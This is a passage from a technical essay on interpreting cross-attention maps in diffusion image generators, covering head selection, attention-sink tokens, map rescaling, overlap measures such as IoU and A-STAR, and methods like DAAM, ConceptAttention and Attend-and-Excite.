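At the best threshold, choosing 30 heads raised the mIoU from 0.7540 to 0.7765, but with 20 or 40 heads the score fell below DAAM's. Going from 30 heads to 20 lowered the score by 7.6 points, more than three times the reported gain. Park and colleagues also chose the number 30 using the same 100 images they used for the comparison, so the improvement may well be smaller on new images, other subjects or other models.

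The last column is better evidence that the heads differ in what they pick out. At every threshold, the thirty heads that rarely respond to animals gave much worse masks than the thirty that often do. But the difference is one of degree. Even the least relevant heads reached 0.6654 at the lowest threshold, perhaps because a single large animal is easy to find.

Head selection can separate the senses of an ambiguous word. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a live mouse and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" highlighted both. The 30 heads for "Animals" highlighted only the animal, and the 30 heads for "Electronics" only the device. DAAM's map, though untidy, was accurate, because the model had used the word in two senses. Averaging the heads had hidden which highlighted patch went with which sense.

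This is a single picture, and the separation depends on knowing which concepts to ask for. Someone who tries different sets of heads until the map fits the object will also get a more plausible map, whether or not those heads did more to produce the object. Park and colleagues rank the heads by their attention weights rather than by how the picture changes when a head is switched off.

### Special tokens take most of the weight

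A Hugging Face forum user called Maximal ran into another difficulty while re-creating Prompt-to-Prompt. In the post *Cross Attention Probabilities in SD 1.4 of start of sentence token*, Maximal reports that the start token receives between 0.90 and 0.99 of the attention weight in most cases, averaged over the latent positions. The post covers several layers and heads but gives no systematic data, and the only reply does not confirm the result. However, the result agrees with the published figure of more than 80% for images that the model has not memorised.

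The words in the prompt share the attention left over from the start token, so a small change in the start token's weight causes a large relative change in theirs. Suppose the start token gets 0.90 of the attention at position A and 0.99 at position B, and "cat" gets 30% of the remainder at both. The weight for "cat" is then 0.03 at A and 0.003 at B. The heatmap shows a bright patch at A and almost nothing at B because the start token's weight is lower at A, even though "cat" gets the same share relative to the other words at both positions.

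Dividing each word's weight by the total for all the words would remove this effect, giving 0.3 at both positions. But it would also hide that the words together received ten times as much weight at A, so it is better to look at both versions.

Newer generators also have heavily attended tokens, but in different places. In the study of FLUX.1 and Z-Image described earlier, Li and colleagues found that the first token is the most attended position in under 1% of FLUX.1's heads. Text position 7 is the most attended in 13% of heads, the last text position in 6%, and the bottom-left corner of the image in 3%. In a prompt of more than a few words, position 7 may hold an ordinary word, which could get a strong map because of its place in the sentence. A reader can check this by adding a word at the front of the prompt and seeing whether the strong map moves with the original word or stays at position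 7.

Removing all three of those positions from FLUX.1 at every step had little effect. The score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the right objects, numbers and colours, fell from 67.14 to 64.81. The score on a benchmark with longer prompts rose from 83.67 to 84.19.

In Qwen-Image, a current diffusion transformer from Alibaba, tokens that the user never sees can take most of the attention paid to text. The model uses a chat model as its text encoder and wraps each prompt in a chat template. Five template tokens that follow the prompt remain in the sequence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention these tokens receive in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. On GenEval's prompts, which average about eight tokens, the five template tokens took 76% of the attention that image positions paid to text. With prompts ten times as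 long, their share fell to 29%, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention, on average, as each prompt token.

Some tokens with little meaning still have informative maps. *FreeText* (2026), a method for putting legible lettering into generated images, uses heavily attended tokens of this kind to find where the lettering should go. The maps of these tokens marked boundaries fairly consistently across steps and layers.

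### Meaning moves between tokens

Each map is labeled with a word from the prompt, but the vector behind it also contains some context from other words, mixed in by the text encoder. Stable Diffusion's encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so in "a cat with a ball", the vector for "ball" can include information about "cat", but not vice versa.

A small amount of mixing can have a large effect because the softmax takes exponentials. Suppose that at a position on the cat, the query scores 4 with "cat" and would score 0 with "ball" without mixing. If the encoder adds a quarter of the vector for "cat" to the vector for "ball", the score for "ball" rises by a quarter of 4, from 0 to 1, and its exponential rises from 1 to about 2.7. The map for "ball" then has a faint second patch on the cat, which looks like noise to anyone who expects only the ball.

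In joint-attention models the mixing continues inside the network, as the study of Qwen-Image shows. The template tokens contain almost nothing about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, most pictures kept their object, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the original. Inside the network, however, these tokens come to hold the object's identity. In one test, an apple still appeared when the researchers stopped the template tokens from attending to the words of the prompt, but it disappeared when they stopped them from attending to the image, once the block covered the first two layers. Apparently the content moves from the words to the image in the first layer, and from the image to the template tokens in the second.

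To test which heads matter, the researchers also ran the model once with "An apple" and once with "A banana", and copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attended most to the words of the prompt, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person instead of a banana. The model generates such a portrait when it gets no prompt. When they started with the heads that attended least to the words, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to turn the apple into a banana.

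These tests used a fast version of the model and a single denoising step, so the details may differ in a normal run. But Li and colleagues got a similar result with the full model when they switched off 288 heads for the last 80% of the steps. Accuracy on GenEval fell from 76.1 to 75.5 when these were the heads that attended most to the prompt's words, and to 51.3 when they were chosen at random.

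A map of "apple" in Qwen-Image that sums over all the heads is worse than noisy, because most of its weight comes from heads that the model can largely do without, at least after the early steps. Some of the tokens that keep the apple in the picture also have no word attached, so nobody would think to map them.

### Faint maps that look strong

Plotting programs usually stretch each map over the full range of colours. Ge and colleagues give the standard formula, which they apply before deciding which words belong to a segment:

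$$\frac{m - \min(m)}{\max(m) - \min(m)}$$

The lowest weight in the map becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, whatever they were before. The invented weights below show how this changes the maps for a noun and a comma.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", raw weight | 0.3000 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |
| "cat", rescaled | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
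| Comma, raw weight | 0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| Comma, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

At position 1, "cat" has more than 200 times the weight of the comma. The highest weight in the "cat" map is 15 times the lowest, compared with only 1.4 times in the comma's map. But after rescaling, the two heatmaps look much alike, and a viewer could reasonably wonder why the model attends to a comma at the cat's head.

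A threshold can select different positions depending on whether it is applied before or after the rescaling. DAAM's rule at τ = 0.4, applied to the raw weights, selects positions 1 and 2 for "cat" and all four positions for the comma, which at least shows that the comma's map is nearly flat. If the program rescales first, the same rule selects positions 1 and 2 for both.

Tang and colleagues show a conspicuous heatmap for a comma in one of their figures, but they warn in the caption that they scaled each map separately and that the comma's actual values are weak. People often share heatmaps without such a warning.

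Rescaling also makes the maps of abstract words harder to interpret. For the prompt "A cinematic romantic kiss between two people", Cole and Grierson found that attention for "kiss" gathered around the lips and faces, though less precisely than for physical objects. The map for "romantic" spread over the whole frame, which they call "a diffuse, scene-wide influence".

A map without edges for "romantic" may mean that the word affects the whole picture, or that it does nothing. A romantic scene differs from an ordinary one in its light and colours as well as in what the lips are doing, so a word that affects all of these could well have such a map. Adjectives sometimes work this way. When Tang and colleagues changed "rusty" to "wooden" in a prompt about a shovel in a clean shed, the shed changed too. If the weights for "romantic" run from 0.050 to 0.060, the word has a steady share of the attention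 everywhere. It has almost none if they run from 0.0005 to 0.0006, but the rescaled heatmaps are identical. Deciding between the two explanations requires the raw weights, and preferably a second run with the same seed and without "romantic".

### ConceptAttention, and whether sharper is better

One response to noisy maps is to compare the outputs of the attention layers instead of using attention weights, as ConceptAttention (Helbling et al., 2025) does. The method works on diffusion transformers such as Flux and needs no training.

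The user lists concepts, each a single token, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". They don't have to be in the prompt. The text encoder turns each concept into a vector. In each of Flux's 18 two-stream layers, the method computes a query, a key and a value for the concept, using the layer's existing text parameters. The concept then attends to the image positions and to the other concepts. The image and the prompt do not attend to the concepts, so adding them doesn't change the picture.

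This attention step gives each concept an output vector, as the ordinary step does for each image position. The method takes the dot product of the two vectors to measure their similarity, then applies a softmax over the concepts at each position to get each concept's map for that layer. The layer also passes an updated concept vector to the next layer, so the concept's vector changes along with the image's. The method then averages the maps over layers, and the published scores use the last ten.

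An output vector is a weighted sum of value vectors, so these maps reflect the content that attention moves, which a map of the weights leaves out. They are also clearly better at finding objects. The table gives mIoU scores out of 100 on ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 photographs with one main object each, and on PascalVOC, another standard set of photographs.

| | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class per image | PascalVOC, several classes |
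|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (Flux) | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
| Raw cross-attention (Flux) | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM (SDXL) | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |

According to the formula Helbling and colleagues give, the raw attention maps in their comparison use queries from the text and keys from the image. These weights determine how much each part of the image contributes to a word's representation, whereas maps from a U-Net show how much a word contributes to each part of the image. The scores therefore don't show how well attention weights in the other direction would have done in Flux.

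Some of the sharpness comes from competition between the concepts. Without the softmax over the list, ConceptAttention's score on ImageNet-Segmentation fell from 71.04 to 64.95. When the concepts could not attend to one another, it fell to 61.96. The map for "dog" therefore depends on what else the user listed. Suppose that at some position "dog" has a similarity of 2, and "grass" and "sky" have 0. The softmax gives "dog" 0.79. If the user keeps the same picture but adds "wolf" to the list, also with a similarity of 2, "dog" drops to 0.44, even before counting any attention between the two concepts.

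Whether the sharper map is a better explanation depends on the claim. It is better for claims about where the dog is, and the scores are good evidence. It can also show where the network represents something the prompt never mentioned, which an attention map for the prompt's words cannot do.

The sharper map is weaker evidence that the word "dog" produced the region than the noisy map is. The method prevents the concept token from affecting the picture, so deleting "dog" from the list of concepts leaves every pixel unchanged, while changing the attention weights of "dog" in the prompt can alter the picture. The benchmark images were photographs, and Helbling and colleagues supplied the name of the object in each one, so the test measured how well Flux recognises a dog, not how it generates one. They fairly describe the maps as showing how the model "sees" an image, but the maps don't show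 how each word of a prompt affected the image.

### Separating noise from signal

A reader who has only ordinary attention maps can still check them by trying several seeds, looking at the raw weights and using a comparison token.

Different seeds put the object in different places, and a meaningful map should follow it. Cole and Grierson used two seeds per prompt, which is enough for a first look but not for choosing among thousands of maps. Suppose an object covers a fifth of the frame, the average in DAAM's segmentation test, and the brightest point of a meaningless map is equally likely to fall anywhere. That point will land on the object in both seeds one time in 25. Each word in one of their clips has 5,400 head-level maps, so if all were meaningless, about 216 would still land on the object in both seeds. With five seeds, about two would do so in all five. Anyone searching two seeds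 for a head that "tracks the cat" will therefore find one even if no such head exists, so any head found this way should be tested on new seeds.

A published heatmap should include its highest and lowest raw weights, which show whether there is anything to explain, and maps for different words should share one colour scale. It also helps to compare each weight with an equal share, which is 1/77, or 0.013, for Stable Diffusion's 77 tokens. But if the start token takes 0.95, the other 76 average only 0.00066. A weight of 0.005 for "cat" is then below an equal share but more than seven times the average of those 76, so a published heatmap should also include the special tokens' share.

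The comparison token is a word that should have no particular place in the picture, such as "a". In a left-to-right encoder, it has to come before the word of interest, because a later token may contain some of that word's meaning. In a U-Net, one can also encode an unrelated word on its own and match it against the queries from the finished run, which leaves the picture unchanged. Park and colleagues score their concept words in much this way.

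In the earlier example, "cat" had a weight of 0.03 at position A and 0.003 at position B because the start token's share differed. If the word "a" has a weight of 0.01 at A and 0.001 at B, then "cat" has three times the weight of "a" at both positions, so the bright patch at A is not specific to "cat". If "a" has a weight of 0.001 at both positions, "cat" has 30 times its weight at A but only three times at B, so the patch is specific to "cat".

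## Overlapping maps when a prompt names several things

Most prompts name several things, and readers have to compare the maps for those things to tell which word produced which part of the picture. This is hard when two maps cover the same region, as they often do. When Wan generated "a cute black cat playing with a ball in front of the Eiffel Tower", Cole and Grierson found that the map for the tower stayed on the tower, while the maps for "cat" and "ball" frequently covered both the cat and the ball. They suggest that attention may follow the relation between the two, here the playing, more than the outline of either. However, they had only two clips of this scene, and several other explanations fit the same maps.

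### Measuring overlap

Suppose a latent has six positions in two rows of three, with the cat on the left and the ball on the right. The weights below are invented.

| | Top left | Top middle | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| "ball" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
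| "cat" minus "ball" | 0.38 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

Intersection over union (IoU) requires masks. At τ = 0.4, the cut-offs under DAAM's rule are 0.16 for "cat" and 0.08 for "ball". The "cat" mask covers the left and middle columns, and the "ball" mask covers the middle and right columns. They share two of the six positions, so the IoU is 0.33. At τ = 0.5, the cut-offs rise to 0.20 and 0.10, the masks no longer overlap, and the IoU is 0.

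Xiao and Legrady avoid the threshold by drawing the last two rows as separate maps. The smaller of the two weights, min(A, B), is high only where both words have high weight. The signed difference, A − B, is positive where A has more weight and negative where B has more. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" stayed on the fruit while the map for "table" spread over the surface, and the apple stood out in the difference map.

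The sign of the difference depends on how the maps are scaled. At the bottom middle position, "cat" leads by 0.06 in raw weight, but dividing each map by its own maximum puts "ball" ahead by 0.60 to 0.45. Xiao and Legrady normalise their maps first, so a positive value does not necessarily mean the word had more raw weight.

Overlap can also be measured without a threshold. Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *A-STAR*, add up the smaller of the two weights at each position and divide by the sum of both maps. Here that gives 0.35 / 1.75 = 0.20, where two identical maps would score 0.5. Kim and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two that never both have weight at the same position. It gives 0.42 here. The same two maps can therefore score 0, 0.20, 0.33 or 0.42, so overlap figures from different papers are comparable only if they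 use the same measure and threshold.

### Why two maps overlap

Two maps can overlap because the words describe the same thing, because the model has blended two things, because the text encoder has given the words similar keys, or because of the way a program combined the maps.

In "a red apple", both words describe one object, so their maps should cover the same region. Kim and colleagues found that, in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, attributes more often ended up on the right object when the maps for the attribute and the object were similar. When a prompt named two separate objects, by contrast, both appeared more often if their maps differed.

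When a generator blends two things named in the prompt, their maps overlap, and the overlap accurately reflects the flawed image. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) describes images of "a cat and a dog" from another generation method, Composable Diffusion, in which a cat's body had a dog's face. Both words reasonably describe such an animal, so separate maps would be misleading.

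Words with similar keys can have overlapping attention maps regardless of what the picture shows. If two words had identical keys, they would have identical attention weights at every position, even if the picture showed the two objects side by side. Their value vectors could still differ, so the words could contribute different content despite having identical maps.

Combining attention maps can create overlap that is absent from the individual maps. Suppose one head gives "cat" weight only on the left and "ball" only on the right, while a second head does the reverse with the same weights. The words never share a position within a head, but their summed maps are identical. Averaging over seeds can also create overlap when objects change position between images. Xiao and Legrady averaged their apple and table maps over 16 seeds. A low threshold also makes masks larger and so more likely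 to overlap.

If the overlap disappears when each head's map is viewed separately, combining the heads produced it, and if it disappears at a slightly higher threshold, the thresholding did. If it is already there at the first denoising step, when the latent contains only noise, similar keys are the likely cause. Cole and Grierson stored every head's map at every step, so their data would allow these checks for "cat" and "ball". Generating "a cat and a ball" from the same seeds, without "playing", would test their explanation.

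### What a longer prompt does to the weights

The attention weights at each position sum to 1 across the tokens, however long the prompt is. Stable Diffusion v1 pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so extra words replace padding and the number of tokens sharing that total stays the same. In a model that does not pad to a fixed length, extra words increase that number.

A prompt's words may receive very little of the attention weight. Li and colleagues, who studied the template tokens in Qwen-Image, also measured attention in FLUX.2, which wraps each prompt in a longer template. With prompts of about eight tokens, the 33 template tokens received 22% of the weight at image positions. The prompt's own tokens received 1.6%, or about 0.2% each, and other image positions received the rest.

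For Qwen-Image, the shares given earlier imply that each prompt token received an average of about 3.0% of the attention paid to text in short prompts (24% divided among eight tokens) and about 0.9% in prompts ten times as long (71% divided among 80). The average fell by less than a factor of ten because part of the template tokens' share shifted to the prompt tokens.

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) tracks the attention given to particular words as prompts grow longer. Its prompts mention a thing that should not simply appear in the picture, for example because the prompt says it is absent. Two rewriting programs expanded the prompts to about five times their length, and in the expanded prompts the word for that thing received 1.04 to 1.45 times the attention of an average word. The main exception was Qwen-Image with clauses such as "No toilet is visible in the frame", where the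 figure was 0.58. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave the same words about average attention (1.05 and 0.99).

Attention is divided less evenly when one concept crowds out another. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) examines 300 such prompts. The dominant concept's token received the most attention in 253 of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 162 in version 2.1. But the larger share may not be why that concept dominates, since *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* concludes that a token's attention weight does not reliably predict whether the model needs that token to match the prompt.

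Having less attention weight to share does not in itself make two words' maps overlap. If every weight of "cat" and "ball" falls to a third of its value, DAAM's masks stay the same, because each cut-off also falls to a third. The shared weight min(A, B) becomes smaller, since two words can never both have more than half of the weight the other tokens leave them. *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) maps the largest weight at each position to show where one token dominates and where several share the attention. In Stable Diffusion, the largest weight would usually be the start token's, so a reader interested in words would have to leave that token out.

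Longer prompts also make overlap more likely because the masks run out of space. If each word's mask covers a fifth of the picture, at most five masks can fit without overlapping. With ten such masks, each position is covered by two on average. Ten words also form 45 pairs, so a reader who looks for an overlapping pair will nearly always find one.

Cole and Grierson give no figures for the overlap they saw in longer prompts, and they tracked at most three things in a prompt. The attention shares measured for FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and the expanded prompts cannot show whether overlap increases with prompt length, because they measure how much weight a word gets, not where in the image it gets that weight. A direct test would add clauses to "a cat and a ball", keep the same seeds, and measure the IoU between the maps for "cat" and "ball" as the prompt grows.

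### Word pairs in DAAM, and the need for a baseline

In 2022, Tang and colleagues measured how much the maps for different words overlap in Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated an image for each of 1,000 COCO captions, made a DAAM mask for every word, and used a parser to find about 8,000 pairs of grammatically related words. For each pair, they calculated the IoU and the share of each word's mask that lay inside the other's. Comparing the two shares shows whether one map is wider. The figures are averages, in percent.

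| Words A and B | Part of A's mask inside B's | Part of B's mask inside A's | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 65.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| All grammatically related pairs | 62.3 | 62.0 | 43.4 |
| Two nouns linked by "and" | 58.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
| Adjective and its noun | 62.4 | 77.6 | 51.1 |
| Subject and its verb | 76.4 | 63.9 | 52.2 |
| Two words for the same thing | 84.8 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

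Coreferent words (words for the same thing, such as a noun and its pronoun) overlapped most, as they should. But unrelated words had an IoU of 47.5, higher than the average for related words, and an adjective and its noun scored less than 4 points above unrelated words. An IoU of 50 for "black" and "cat" is therefore weak evidence that the model attached the colour to the cat, since unrelated words score nearly as high.

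The size of the masks explains much of this. Two masks that each cover 65% of a picture, placed at random, share on average 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 of it and together cover 0.88, which gives an IoU of about 0.48. Two masks that each cover 20% share 0.04 and together cover 0.36, which gives an IoU of about 0.11. An IoU of 0.3 would therefore be low for two large masks and high for two small ones. Real masks also gather on the main subject, so random placement is only a rough guide. A better baseline is the IoU between words with masks of similar size in the same kind of prompt.

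Which map is wider is informative too. On average, 77.6% of a noun's mask lay inside its adjective's, but only 62.4% of the adjective's lay inside the noun's, so adjectives had the wider maps. Verbs had wider maps than their subjects. Tang and colleagues suggest that verbs put the subject in the context of its surroundings. (For verbs and their objects, they report an IoU of 55.4 although only 46.3% of the verb's mask lies inside the object's. One of these must be wrong, because an IoU can't be larger than either share.)

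### Giraffes and zebras

Because the maps for nouns linked by "and" overlapped, Tang and colleagues tested whether similar nouns interfere with each other. They generated 1,000 images from prompts that joined two nouns with "and". About half the prompts, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", paired nouns from the same category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The rest, such as "a cake and a bus", paired nouns from different categories. For each image, three people chose the objects they could see from a list of 28, and the image counted as correct if both nouns were among the most common choices.

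The model drew both things in 52% of images for similar nouns and 61% for dissimilar ones. The two maps overlapped about twice as much for similar nouns, with a mean IoU of 46.7, compared with 22.9 for dissimilar ones. The dissimilar nouns are the right baseline, rather than unrelated words in COCO captions (47.5), because their prompts use the same short template as the similar nouns.

Overlap was also closely related to failure. When the IoU was 0.4 or less, 71.7% to 77.5% of images were correct, depending on whether the nouns were similar. When it was 0.6 or more, 9.8% to 36% were correct. Overlap is therefore a useful warning sign for someone sorting through thousands of images.

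The result is weaker evidence that overlap causes an object to go missing, because a missing zebra can itself produce the overlap. If the model draws only a giraffe, DAAM still marks a region for "zebra", and the giraffe is the most zebra-like region available. DAAM also sums attention over all the steps, including those after the zebra was lost. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring similarity at the tenth of 50 steps and found the same tendency, though the model may already have settled on a single object by then.

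Overlap does not always mean the image is wrong. Tang and colleagues found that, even among correct images, maps for similar nouns overlapped more than maps for dissimilar ones. When a zebra stands beside a giraffe, the map for "giraffe" can partly cover the zebra because the two animals have a lot in common.

### Adjectives that spread beyond their nouns

To find out whether the wide maps of adjectives reflect real influence, Tang and colleagues changed the adjective and kept all the attention weights from the original prompt, as in Prompt-to-Prompt. Besides the shovel prompt mentioned earlier, they tested a prompt about a rolling ball. A "bumpy" ball rolled down rugged ground, a "smooth" ball down flatter ground and a "spiky" ball through spiky blades of grass. Changing the colour of a car also changed the tint of the street, which they could see after cropping out the car.

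The adjective's map spread across the scene, and changing the adjective changed the scene, which is consistent with the map. This is better evidence than a heatmap alone, but it comes from three prompts, and the researchers did not measure effect sizes.

Changing the image by replacing an adjective does not show that the adjective's influence went through its own attention map. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the encoder may already have mixed "rusty" into the vector for "shed". Replacing "rusty" with "wooden" changes the value vectors for both the adjective and "shed", and either change could produce a wooden shed. Replacing only the adjective's vector and keeping the original vectors for all later words would separate the two routes.

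### Where the text encoder comes in

Kim and colleagues looked for the source of overlap in the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, words with similar encoder vectors tended to have similar attention maps, and the correlation was strongest at the first denoising step. The latent contains no recognizable objects at that step, so the overlap cannot come from the picture. The correlation weakened over the later steps, when the picture's content had more effect on the queries.

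They also derived an approximate formula for the similarity of two maps in a single head:

$$\cos(A_i, A_j) \approx \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(k_i-k_j)^\top W^2 (k_i-k_j)\right)$$

Here k_i and k_j are the encoder's vectors for the two words. The matrix W² gives more weight to differences that the head's queries are sensitive to. If the vectors are identical, the exponent is 0 and the maps have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls to about 0.61 when the weighted squared distance between the vectors is 1, and to about 0.14 when it is 4. The formula assumes that there are many positions and that the start token takes nearly all the attention weight.

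Kim and colleagues found that words that belong together in a prompt, such as "black" and "car" in "a black car and a white clock", had vectors about as similar as those of words that don't, such as "car" and "clock". Ideally, the related words would have more similar vectors. The encoder's self-attention did reflect the grammatical relations, with "clock" attending more to "white". They think this information mostly fails to reach the output because the encoder's start token receives about 20 times as much attention as other tokens, so related words have little effect on one another.

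T-SAM, the proposed correction, changes the latent during the first half of the steps so that the similarities between cross-attention maps more closely match the pattern in the encoder's self-attention. On 4,000 varied prompts, it raised the score on a question-answering test of whether the image matched the prompt from 0.79 to 0.83. The gain is modest and does not prove the diagnosis, because T-SAM leaves the encoder's vectors unchanged.

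In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) changed the token vectors directly. They encoded a whole prompt, replaced every token's vector except one with the vector for padding, and generated an image from the result. A vision-language model then judged whether the image showed the thing the token belonged to. The main experiments used 1,053 prompts and FLUX-schnell, a fast version of Flux with a T5 text encoder.

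Usually only one or two tokens carried the meaning of a word or phrase. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough. In words and phrases of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the named thing by themselves. With those tokens removed, about 98% of the good images stayed good, and the share of images that failed to match the prompt fell from 16.5% to 13%.

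This makes the map for any phrase harder to interpret. A reader who opens the map for "San", or adds up the maps for all the tokens, may be looking mainly at tokens the model can do without. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure attention weights, so we can't tell from their results whether the important token has the brightest map. But their results can help a reader choose which map to look at. In encoders that read from left to right, the token that carries the meaning is the last one in the word or phrase, while in T5 it can be anywhere in it. With CLIP, as in SDXL-Turbo, most of the meaning is in a special token, which a word-by-word display usually leaves out.

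Mixing between different things was less common. Among 15,950 pairs of items in the same prompt, one item's vector produced the other item in 10.65% of cases. This estimate is rough because the vision-language model agreed with people in only 81% of the cases that people checked for this experiment. The result suggests that mixed vectors can explain some overlapping maps in Flux, but probably not most.

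When mixing happens, it can change what a word means. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the model drew a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues encoded "standing zebra" separately and put the resulting vectors into the full prompt, and the model then drew the animal. On 110 prompts chosen because they mislead models in this way, the same fix reduced errors from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev. An attention map for "zebra" could be bright exactly on the crossing without revealing the problem, which is in the word's vector.

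### The neglected frog

Some maps mislead because the thing they are supposed to show was left out of the picture. Chefer and colleagues call this omission "catastrophic neglect". In one of their Stable Diffusion examples, the prompt named a cat and a frog, but the picture had no frog. The cat's map highlighted the cat, while the frog's map highlighted irrelevant regions. The researchers conclude that such maps are "misleading and inaccurate" and do not work as explanations.

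Attend-and-Excite is meant to give each named subject at least one position where its word has a high weight. At each step in the first half of generation, it averages the maps on the 16 × 16 grid, removes the start token and applies a softmax to the remaining tokens. It then smooths the maps, finds the subject with the lowest peak, and changes the latent to raise that peak. The required peak increases in stages from 0.05 to 0.8. The maps are smoothed because a single position with a high weight may contain only something like an animal's silhouette, so even a strong peak does not guarantee an object.

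With this correction the frog appeared, and each map highlighted the right animal. Chefer and colleagues write that the maps "can now be considered a faithful explanation". The maps do now locate the animals, but they may not match what caused the output. The frog's bright patch is weak evidence that they do, because the method deliberately raised the attention weight there.

The intervention is more informative than the map. Changing the latent so that "frog" gained weight somewhere made a frog appear, which suggests that low weight, or something closely tied to it, had kept the frog out. A further test would be to take the corrected latent halfway through, delete "frog" from the prompt and finish the generation. If a frog still appeared, the altered latent would already have contained it, and later attention to the word would have contributed little to producing it.

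The original map may also have shown the weights accurately, with rescaling alone producing the bright patch. A low peak in the raw weights would come closer to explaining the missing frog than the patch's location would.

### What correcting overlap shows about cause

Agarwal and colleagues argue that raising the peak of a word's attention map is not enough if two words' maps peak in the same place. In their example of a bear and a turtle, the two maps overlapped heavily and only the bear appeared. For "a cat and a dog", Stable Diffusion omitted one of the animals with more than 80% of the seeds they tried. Their method, A-STAR, changes the latent at each step to reduce the overlap score described earlier, and a second loss keeps each word's map from fading.

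They tested the losses separately by having one model write a caption for each image and another compare the caption with the prompt.

| | Two animals | Animal and object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Reducing overlap only | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Preventing fading only | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

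Reducing overlap improved the scores. This intervention is better evidence that overlap causes failure than a correlation between the two would be. But preventing fading and Attend-and-Excite, which only raises the weakest peak, helped about as much, and neither tries to separate the maps. Overlap may be one cause of missing objects, or all three methods may help by giving the neglected word more influence in some part of the latent.

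All three also change the latent and let the network compute new weights from it. This changes every query, the self-attention and the rest of the computation, so we can't credit the better image to the lower overlap alone. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) makes the causal claim in its title. It proposes that when two words share a region, the one with more weight dominates it, and that separating the maps gives the weaker word a region where it isn't dominated. Its method also reduces overlap during denoising, which supports this mechanism but doesn't rule out the effects of the other changes.

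Some later work suggests that low overlap is too simple a goal. *AI-T2I* (2026) points out that most methods push different words' maps apart but ignore a word whose own map is scattered across the picture, so it adds a loss to gather each map together. Kim and colleagues found that CONFORM, a method that pushes maps apart, sometimes separated things in the picture too strictly, which supports the view that the maps' arrangement affects the layout.

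The personalisation method *MultiCompose* (2026) provides some evidence that the text vectors play a role. In SDXL, its learned vectors for a particular dog and guitar gave well-separated maps. With an older method, Custom Diffusion, the dog's map spread over the whole image, the guitar's map had no clear shape, and images with several subjects were worse. The two methods may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors. It shows only that the maps and the image quality changed together.

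A correction can also improve the maps by its own measure but damage the picture. *Detail++* (2025) uses a loss that aligns the centres of attention maps. For "a dog wearing a yellow hollow wreath", the loss moved attention into the wreath's empty middle, which can cause the subjects to blend. *Detail++* recommends turning the correction off in such cases. The centre of a map poorly describes where a ring-shaped object is. An overlap score has a similar weakness, because a ring and the dog inside it may need to share a region.

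An experiment could test whether overlap keeps the turtle from appearing by leaving the latent unchanged and editing only the attention weights of the two words. At each position the words share, it would move weight from "bear" to "turtle" while keeping their sum the same. A control run would move the same amount of weight at positions they don't share. If the turtle appeared only in the first run, the evidence that overlap is the cause would be much stronger.

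## What the maps do not show about composition

Attention maps don't show which object does what to which, how many objects the prompt specified, or what it excluded. This is true even when the generator draws everything named in the prompt and each word's map stays on its own object.

### Who chases whom

Two pictures with opposite meanings can have the same attention maps for the main words in their prompts. For example, "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat" could both produce a picture with the cat on the left and the dog on the right. In the first picture both animals run to the right, so the cat is chasing the dog, and in the second both run to the left, so the dog is chasing the cat. In both pictures, the map for "cat" is bright on the left and the map for "dog" is bright on the right. The map for "chasing" probably covers both animals, since Tang and colleagues found that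 a verb's map usually contains most of its subject's map.

An attention map for the word "cat" gives each position one number, which can't show whether the cat is chasing or being chased. Someone looking at a heatmap laid over the picture can tell who is chasing whom, but only because the picture shows which way the animals face.

The model can carry the roles of chaser and chased in its value vectors rather than its attention weights. In a left-to-right text encoder, the vector for "dog" in "a cat chasing a dog" can include the fact that something is chasing the dog. In "a dog chasing a cat", "dog" comes before the verb, so its vector can't include anything about the chase. If the first entry of a value vector stands for looking like a dog and the second for being chased, "dog" might have the value vector (3, 1) in the first prompt and (3, 0) in the second. At a position where its attention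 weight is 0.2, "dog" contributes (0.6, 0.2) in the first case and (0.6, 0) in the second, but the map shows 0.2 for both.

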